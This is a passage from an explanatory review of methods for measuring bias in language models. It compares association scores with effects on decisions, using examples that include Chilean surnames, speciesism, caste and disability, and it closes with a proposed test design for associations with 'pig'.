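Morehouse and colleagues connect such results with the lesson about recycling, that a measure best predicts a behaviour when it is as specific as that behaviour. They describe a researcher who wants to know whether a model would affect hiring. One paper reports that models consistently pair "surgeon" with John and "nurse" with Emily. Another reports that a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of similar quality. These results are compatible because pairing words and rating résumés are different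 tasks. An association inside a model may also not appear in its output. Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal representations exaggerated the biases of its training text, but the text it generated did not.

### Users and the words for their group

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that the lack of correlation is unsurprising. They call a model fair if it works equally well for users from different groups. In their thought experiment, people from the north, east, west and south all write with the same seven words: an ordinary negative word, a positive one, a neutral one, "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern". Each group uses the name of one other region as a negative word, and nobody uses the name of their own.

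A program that learns from this text to recognise positive and negative remarks will link all four names with negative sentiment, yet it will classify what every group writes correctly. Removing the negative association from "northern" would not help northern users, who never write the word, and would harm southern users, because the program could no longer classify a quarter of what they write.

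The example also contains a shared association. Before the developer's change, all four names are equally negative, so a difference-based score for any two of them is zero. Afterwards, comparing "northern" with any other name gives a score above zero, although the other three groups are portrayed as before.

Cabello and colleagues argue that a bad association can worsen the service a group's own members get only if those members use the words for their group more often than other people do, or use them differently. They cite evidence that people often mention their own group less than outsiders do. Democrats on Twitter mention Donald Trump and the Republican party more than Republicans do, and the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user of Chinese social media is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception.

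They then measured 13 masked language models with three association scores for gender and occupation, including Kurita and colleagues' score, which is calculated from word probabilities. To measure fairness, they used sentences with a missing word, such as one about a man who waits for three hours and then starts to do something, and checked how often a model's first choice matched the words that men and women had supplied. The smaller RoBERTa model had one of the larger probability-based bias scores, −2.32, but one of the smallest gaps between how often it matched men's words and how often it matched women's.

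Cabello and colleagues report the sign of each correlation but not its size. A rough calculation from their tables gives a correlation of −0.04 between the size of the probability-based score and the size of the gap in first choices. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.52, which is too wide to exclude a substantial correlation. Their thought experiment is stronger than these data because it proves that a model can have one of the two properties without the other.

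Their kind of fairness also covers only the people who write to a model. An employer may use a model to judge a job applicant who never writes to it, and bad associations could still harm that applicant.

### Chilean surnames in eight models

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) directly tests whether associations carry over into judgements about people. It uses surnames from Chile, where earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago found that surnames cluster by wealth and neighbourhood. The study compares ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. It includes the rare names because elite surnames are often unusual, and a model might react to rarity alone.

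Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses. To measure association, the study had each model divide 100 points between higher-status and lower-status outcomes for a surname, once for university prestige and once for type of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to high-status outcomes. To measure decisions, the study used 192 invented profiles of candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile had three otherwise identical versions, one with an elite surname, one with a common surname and one with no name. "Decision leakage" is the difference between the decision scores for the elite and common versions.

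| Model | Association, elite minus common | Decision score, elite minus common | 95% interval | In standard deviations | Equivalent to no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.349 to 0.323 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | −0.375 to 0.526 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.656 to 0.443 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −4.057 to 1.120 | −0.049 | No |
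| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | −0.891 to 1.927 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.057 to 0.005 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.010 to 0.286 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −6.901 to 4.443 | −0.034 | No |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, and in all eight models when the comparison was with rare surnames. But in five models, an equivalence test ruled out any effect on decisions as large as 0.10 standard deviations, a limit the study set in advance. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to draw a conclusion. Llama showed a small advantage for elite names, close to the limit.

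Some models also made the association when they were not forced to. When the prompt allowed them to reply that a surname is not enough to go on, Gemini still inferred a status for every elite surname and for no others. Yet its decisions hardly differed between elite and other surnames. The two GPT models, DeepSeek and Qwen never inferred a status when they could decline, although they had divided up the points when the prompt required it.

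Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the size of the effect on decisions correlated at 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79 by the usual approximation, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent. The correlation also depends on the units. It was calculated from raw score points, and the scores from Llama and DeepSeek cover a much narrower range than those from the other models. With the effects in standard deviations, as in the table, the correlation is −0.19. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair it was 0.065 (p = 0.565), but these come from the same eight models and are not 80 independent observations.

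The individual rows are better evidence. Gemini, Claude and Mistral each gave elite surnames at least 40 points more for high status, but gave almost the same scores to candidates who differed only in surname. Inferring discrimination from the association would have been badly wrong for these tasks.

The tasks may have made the name easy to ignore. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and each prompt presented one candidate, whereas Marcuzzi and colleagues found their largest gaps when a model had to choose between two people with no evidence to decide between them. A version without explicit weights for the evidence also showed no reliable advantage for elite names. Plans to repeat some runs and to try the prompts in an English-language setting were dropped when spending reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore hold for one set of prompts,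 and Abdullah X warns that a small average effect does not show that a model is fair in use.

### Decisions that are equally bad for everyone

All these measures of treatment are also differences. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared error rates between groups, Cabello and colleagues compared men with women, and the Chilean study subtracted the score for a common surname from the score for an elite one. Treatment that is equally bad for both groups therefore cancels out, just as an association shared by both groups cancels out in an association test.

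In the Chilean data, for example, Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles 2.74 points lower with an elite surname than with no name, and 3.28 points lower with a common surname. Both drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between them is 0.54 points, the figure in the table, which counts as equivalent to no effect. Judging from the study's standardised figures, one standard deviation is about 17 points for this model, so the drops are roughly 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations. Both exceed the 0.10 limit the study applied to the difference between them.

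Abdullah X attributes the drop to the presence of any name, since it also occurred with rare surnames. That is plausible, but all the surnames came from a study of Chile, so without names from elsewhere we can't tell whether Qwen gives lower scores to all named candidates or only to those with Chilean names. If every applicant had a Chilean surname, an equal drop would not change their ranking. It would matter if there were a fixed pass mark, or if some applicants had names that did not cause a drop.

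The difference between groups is the right measure of discrimination in Tetlock and Arkes's sense, which is unequal treatment of equally qualified people. Testing whether a system treats a whole set of groups badly requires a standard outside those groups. The Chilean study has one, a fixed rule that determines the correct score for each profile. But Llama's scores differed from the correct ones by an average of 58 points, apparently because it used a different scale, so even a very large departure from the standard may have nothing to do with the people in the profiles.

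## Testing a kind of bias that has not been tested before

Researchers who test for gender bias can borrow word lists from psychology, hire annotators who recognise a sexist sentence, and swap "he" for "she". For a new kind of bias, they may have no such lists, annotators or word pairs. The associations that a difference-based score misses are then a bigger problem, because the researchers have no independent way to tell what it should have detected.

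### Missing word lists, annotators and counterparts

In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) tested whether English text associates moral concern more closely with humans than with animals. They knew of no published word lists for concern or indifference, so they started with a few words such as "care" and "apathy" and added related ones from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The lists suit their question, but they don't include words such as "slaughtered", "edible" or "dirty", so the test cannot detect whether text associates animals with those words.

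Takeshita and Rzepka looked for animals in the best-known datasets for testing social bias, including CrowS-Pairs, and found that none of them covered species. In January 2024 they also searched the main archive of research papers on language processing. The search returned 2,380 results for "racism", 1,690 for "sexism" and five for "speciesism", and none of those five papers was about speciesism.

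Annotators may not supply the missing list either. ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, labels the sentence "I ate broccoli, chicken liver, fava beans, with a nice chianti" as morally acceptable. Takeshita and Rzepka count it among 163 speciesist items in the part of the dataset they examined. They also point to a well-known critique of faulty items in bias datasets. The critique discusses a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon and another about betting on a horse, but does not criticise eating fish or racing horses.

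Most people would probably agree with the annotators of ETHICS, but a tester who asks such annotators to mark harmful words about pigs may get a list without "slaughtered". Takeshita and Rzepka had the opposite problem, because one of them, a specialist in animal ethics, labelled the 163 items alone.

The third thing missing is a suitable counterpart for the matched pair. A tester has to replace "pig" in "The pig is ready for slaughter", but "person" makes the sentence absurd, "dog" compares a farmed animal with a pet, and "cow" has the same association. Takeshita and Rzepka also argue that a model should not write the same text about humans and animals, so equal scores after a swap would be the wrong goal.

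Disability lacks a counterpart for another reason. Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, tested whether three masked models prefer insults to compliments in pairs such as "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the insulting version comes out as more probable. For disability, Elsafoury used only words for disabled people, because words for people without disabilities are not in common use. Some of the results for BERT:

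| Attribute | Marginalised groups | Other groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 58.0% | 50.1% | 7.9 points |
| Religion | 52.3% | 55.5% | −3.2 points |
| Sexual orientation | 57.6% | 71.4% | −13.8 points |
| Disability | 68.2% | – | – |

A test that required a difference between groups would have had no result for disability, although BERT's figure for disability, 68.2%, is its second highest. For sexual orientation, insults scored higher than compliments more often than not for both groups, but the difference alone would suggest only a bias against straight people. Elsafoury suggests that the models may associate profanity with any mention of sexual orientation.

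However, these levels are hard to interpret without a baseline. The insults and compliments came from GPT-3, and some don't fit the template, as in "You are a incredible" and "You are a awful", so a model with no preference may not score exactly 50%. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Caste ranks many groups, and the result can depend on the castes of both the evaluator and the candidate, so a test that compares one fixed pair of groups does not fit it. *Sima AIunty* (2026) had models rate possible marriage partners from the point of view of someone of a given caste. Llama favoured candidates of the same caste, and its ratings also depended on how close the two castes were. Telling it to ignore caste reduced the same-caste advantage, but ratings still varied with closeness. If a model always favours the evaluator's own caste, averaging over evaluators from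 every caste can give all candidates the same score and hide the bias.

Bias may also be largest for caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used cues that hint at a person's group without naming it. In models with public weights, caste had the highest average bias score of all the categories tested (0.60), and gender, the category with the longest history of testing, had the lowest.

Combinations of identities create a similar difficulty. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) explain that a group such as poor men can attract stereotypes that apply neither to men nor to poor people in general. First names are little help in testing for these stereotypes because they rarely reveal a person's sexual orientation, weight or disability.

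Their own method scores each word twice, once for whether it lies closer to men or women and once for whether it lies closer to White or Black people, which places it in one of four quarters. Of the personality traits they tested, 59% fell in the quarter for White men and 5% in the quarter for Black women. In the version for word vectors, a word's position depends on two separate differences, so a trait linked to Black women, but not to women or Black people in general, could end up near the middle.

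### Letting an algorithm choose the groups and the words

Swinger and colleagues designed a search that needs neither predefined groups nor a list of harmful words. The tester supplies a set of word vectors and a list of names, and the algorithm does the rest in four steps:

1. It removes names with another common meaning, such as "May" and "Virginia", and sorts the remaining first names into 12 clusters of similar vectors.
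2. It sorts the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to be topics such as food, jobs and sport.
3. Within each topic, it assigns every word to the name group with the closest average vector. For each group it then keeps the three words with the highest value of

   (average of the group − average of all the groups) · (word − average of the topic)

4. It tests whether the link between each group and its three words is stronger than a search of this kind would find by chance.

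The last step is necessary because a search through thousands of words will always find some that look strongly associated with a group. The algorithm rotates all the name vectors together in a random direction. This preserves the distances among the names and among the words but destroys any real alignment between names and words. The algorithm then selects the best words again and records their score. After 10,000 rotations, the p-value is roughly the share of rotations that scored at least as high as the original. Because the selection is repeated after each rotation, the p-value accounts for the search within each topic. A further correction limits the expected share of false findings among all the results to 5%.

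With 12 groups and 64 topics, there are 768 possible results for each set of vectors. Swinger and colleagues then asked crowdworkers in the United States which group society would stereotypically link with each set of three words:

| Vectors | Significant associations | Crowd chose the same group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

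The last two columns cover only the 12 topics with the strongest associations. Workers chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have matched roughly one time in eight. To take part, workers had to pass a test on recognising the name groups, and only 37% passed.

The search found several groups and stereotypes that no one had specified in advance. In word2vec, it matched "aggravated robbery" with a mostly male cluster of names that included Demetrius and Jamell, and "illegal immigrant" with a cluster that was 70% Hispanic. Another cluster consisted of Israeli names, which a tester in the United States might not have thought to include. But no Asian American cluster appeared until the researchers used surnames, and the search would still miss a group without distinctive names.

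Swinger and colleagues write that finding no biases in a set of vectors is evidence for a lack of bias, but it is evidence only about associations that distinguish the groups from one another, because the formula subtracts the average of all the groups. The third step can also miss associations because it assigns each word to a single group. If "robbery" were very close to two groups, only the closer one could receive it. The researchers mention that a tester can leave this restriction out.

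The same search could use animal names, but "slaughtered" would stand out for a cluster of farmed animals only if the list also included pets or wild animals.

Newer searches apply a similar idea to chatbots. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2025) analyzes text that models write freely and extracts the concepts they associate with different groups. *IndiCASA* (2025) tests models on Indian stereotypes about caste, disability and other categories. It also uses open-ended text, because fixed answer options can hide biases that nobody anticipated.

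In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose possible biases for a task such as hiring, and then test whether each one changes the decisions. They found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier work had not identified. But a model that proposes biases may miss the same ones as human annotators. If its training text treats eating pigs as normal, it may never suggest testing for that assumption.

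### Networks of free associations

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses words that people and models produce themselves. The human data come from an experiment in which people saw a cue word and wrote the first three words that came to mind. A second dataset contains answers to the same cues from three language models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku). About 12,000 cues were used, with 100 repetitions of each.

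Abramski and colleagues turn the answers into a network in which every word is a point and every cue is connected to its responses. If "cat" appears 20 times in response to "dog", the connection has a weight of 20. To measure what a word is associated with, they give it some "activation" and let this spread. At each step, each word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights.

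In an invented example, "pig" starts with 100 units and has connections to "farm" (weight 30), "bacon" (15) and "dirty" (5). After one step, "pig" has 50 units, "farm" 30, "bacon" 15 and "dirty" 5. In the next step, "bacon" passes 7.5 units to its own neighbours, so a word that nobody gave in response to "pig" can still receive units. The amount a word has at the end is the strength of its association with "pig".

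For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, the researchers used people's ratings of how positive or negative thousands of words are, instead of choosing attribute words. They tested whether the words with more activation had higher ratings. "Muslim" had more negative associations than "christian" in the human network, but more positive ones in Mistral and Llama 3. "African" had relatively negative associations in all four networks. For sexual orientation, all three models showed a difference between groups, but the human network showed almost none.

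This method leaves the vocabulary open, but it also discards levels. Some words receive a lot of activation whatever the starting point, so the researchers rescale the results, first within each group and then across the groups for each word. If a word has 0.20 units from each of two groups, the second rescaling turns both figures into 0.71, and it does the same if the word has only 0.02 units from each. Publishing the levels from before the rescaling would make a shared association visible.

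The type of rescaling can also change the conclusion. In a test of emotions towards American political parties, one common rescaling method linked all eight emotions in the human network more strongly with Republicans than with Democrats, including joy and sadness. Abramski and colleagues chose another method, partly because its results agreed better with a theory that opposite emotions attach to opposite parties. For a new kind of bias, there may be no theory on which to base the choice, so a tester should publish the results of both methods.

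### Results for animals from different designs

Leach and colleagues applied a test like the WEAT to seven sets of word vectors, trained on text from websites, books, films and conversations. For each group they measured closeness to words for concern, minus closeness to words for indifference. They did the same with words for value and worthlessness. The table gives the standardised differences between humans and five other groups, and a positive figure means that humans were closer to concern or value:

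| Humans compared with | Concern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Companion animals, such as dogs | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.42 |
| Appealing wild animals, such as dolphins | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Food animals, such as pigs | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| Unappealing wild animals, such as snakes | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Worthless objects, such as rubble | 1.30 | 1.35 |

A tester who compared humans only with pets, and only on concern, would have found no significant difference. Leach and colleagues conclude that language represents humans and pets in largely the same way. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes a fairly large difference.

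The objects provide a rough scale for the other figures. On value, food animals were nearly as far from humans as rubble and garbage were, but on concern they were much closer to humans. The result for appealing wild animals is less reliable because two of the eight words in that list, "bear" and "bears", are also verbs.

The choice of comparison had an even larger effect in Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*. They gave eight chatbots three psychological tests designed for people:

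- **Stated attitudes:** On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist views, people had averaged 3.6. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3.
- **Sinking boats:** When only one boat could be saved, the models nearly always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them. This preference was stronger than that of adults or children.
- **Scarce medicine:** When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, every model answered that saving either was equally right. People favoured the human.

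The models look less speciesist than people in two tests and more speciesist in the third. The researchers suggest that models may favour humans for their mental abilities rather than their species. They add that the third test drew attention to those abilities, which may have affected the answers.

Other studies examined what models write about animals. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, asked GPT-3 what various animals are good for. For dogs it wrote "companionship, hunting, herding, protection", and for pigs "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". The prompt was the same for both animals, so it does not explain the contrast, even though the question encourages answers about usefulness and one of the examples in the prompt listed meat as a use of sheep.

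In another test, GPT-3 was given sentences such as "Cows and camels both cannot fly" and asked which animals are slaughtered. In this case it answered that both are. A forced choice between cows and camels would not have allowed that answer.

Jotautaitė and colleagues did a larger test of this kind. They asked seven chatbots to continue phrases such as "Eating a pig" and "Eating a dog", and two people who did not know the hypothesis coded the results:

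| Continuations | Pigs, cows and chickens | Cats, dogs and dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or approved of the act | 54.9% | 5% |
| Used euphemisms | 67% | 12.7% |
| Justified the violence | 24.4% | 1.6% |

The table gives a rate for each group of animals, so readers can calculate the difference and also see that euphemisms were common for farmed animals. The coders agreed on 98.4% of their decisions, perhaps because they looked for specific features instead of judging whether a text was biased. But many phrases were about killing or eating, so the rates do not show how often the models would raise these subjects unprompted.

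The remaining tests had models make moral judgements. Hagendorff and colleagues tested Delphi, a model trained on people's everyday moral views, which classified killing a cat as wrong, killing a pig as okay and killing a pig on the street as cruel. Takeshita and Rzepka tested GPT-4 on their 163 items. It classified one act as wrong and 100 as not wrong, and answered "unknown" for 62. When prompted to consider anti-speciesism and veganism, it classified 101 as wrong. The second prompt comes close to supplying the answer, so the second result mainly shows that GPT-4 could apply that standard when asked.

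SpeciesismBench, a benchmark by Jotautaitė and colleagues, contains 1,009 first-person statements, such as one about enjoying a new pigskin jacket. The 18 models tested classified an average of 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 37% as morally wrong. The share classified as morally wrong varied with how the animal was used, from 32% for food to 54% for fur.

The 86% score is hard to interpret because every statement in the benchmark is speciesist by design, so a model that labelled any sentence about an animal speciesist would score 100%. Adding harmless statements, such as one about watching a pig sleep, would show how much of the score comes from labelling sentences indiscriminately. The difference between the results for food and fur is more informative because a general tendency to approve or disapprove cannot explain it.

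The 2022 study by Takeshita and colleagues compared frames for the same animal, a method that could not have produced most of these findings. It cannot measure how much more readily a model accepts eating a pig than eating a dog, how far food animals are from worthless objects, or how often a model condemns the use of animals for food. It could have found some of the euphemisms, and it did find "harvested" in RoBERTa. None of the later tests varied "it" and "she", so they cannot show whether that wording matters. They also used different models, so they cannot show which associations the 2022 study missed in the four models it tested.

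### A test for "pig"

The following design is inferred from these studies, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. It assumes that the tester can see the model's word probabilities. If a chatbot doesn't provide them, the tester can ask it for the missing word many times and count the answers.

The tester first records levels, meaning the probability of every word in the vocabulary after "The pig is ___" and in a few dozen other sentences, including some that present the pig as a thing and others that present it as a person. The tester publishes these figures before subtracting anything, so that anyone who later thinks of a better comparison can make it without repeating the experiment.

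Next come several baselines. A cow shares the pig's role on farms, a dog is an animal that people in many countries do not eat, a person is not an animal in the everyday sense, and a table is not alive. These invented probabilities, per thousand, show why one baseline is not enough:

| Word | Pig | Cow | Dog | Person | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slaughtered | 12 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dirty | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
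| small | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

"Slaughtered" is no more likely for the pig than for the cow, but it is 30 times more likely for the pig than for the dog, so it is associated with farmed animals in general. "Dirty" is more likely for the pig than for anything else in the table. "Small" is equally likely for everything in the table, presumably because it fits almost any noun. If "killed" had the same figures as "small", every comparison would show a difference of zero, and the tester would have a reason to look further only from how likely the word was overall.

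At this stage, the tester should not restrict the vocabulary, but keep every word that ranks high for "pig", whether by its level or by its ratio to any baseline. With 50,000 words and four baselines, there are 200,000 ratios, and many will look large by chance. One remedy is to search for words in half of the sentences and keep only those that also stand out in the other half.

People judge the words only after that. The tester should ask them whether a word describes killing, attributes a fault or disguises harm, rather than whether it is biased. Takeshita and Rzepka recommend annotators who oppose speciesism. If these were the only annotators, critics could object that they find bias everywhere, so the tester should also recruit members of the public and report the two sets of judgements separately.

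The fourth part tests whether the associations appear in what the model writes. The prompts should be the same for each animal, such as "Write a short story about a pig", and should not mention food or killing. Coders then count, for each animal, the stories in which it becomes food. A model's actions may also differ from what it writes. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that benchmarks based on written answers do not measure what models do when they have tools, so a further test could have the model order a meal for a guest who has not mentioned meat.

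Before seeing any results, the tester should write down what a null result would exclude. Suppose the pig becomes food in 100 of 1,000 stories about it, and the cow in 100 of another 1,000. The difference is zero, with a 90% interval of about 2.2 percentage points either way, so an equivalence test could rule out a gap of five points. It would not rule out an association between food and both animals, each of which becomes food in 10% of its stories.

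If the pig became food in none of the 1,000 stories, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the absolute rate is below about 0.3% for this model and these prompts. That calculation treats the stories as independent, so the tester should use many different prompts.

The 0.3% limit also assumes that the coders notice every case. To check this, the tester can mix in stories that describe slaughter in euphemisms. If the coders miss half of these, the limit for such stories rises to 0.6%.
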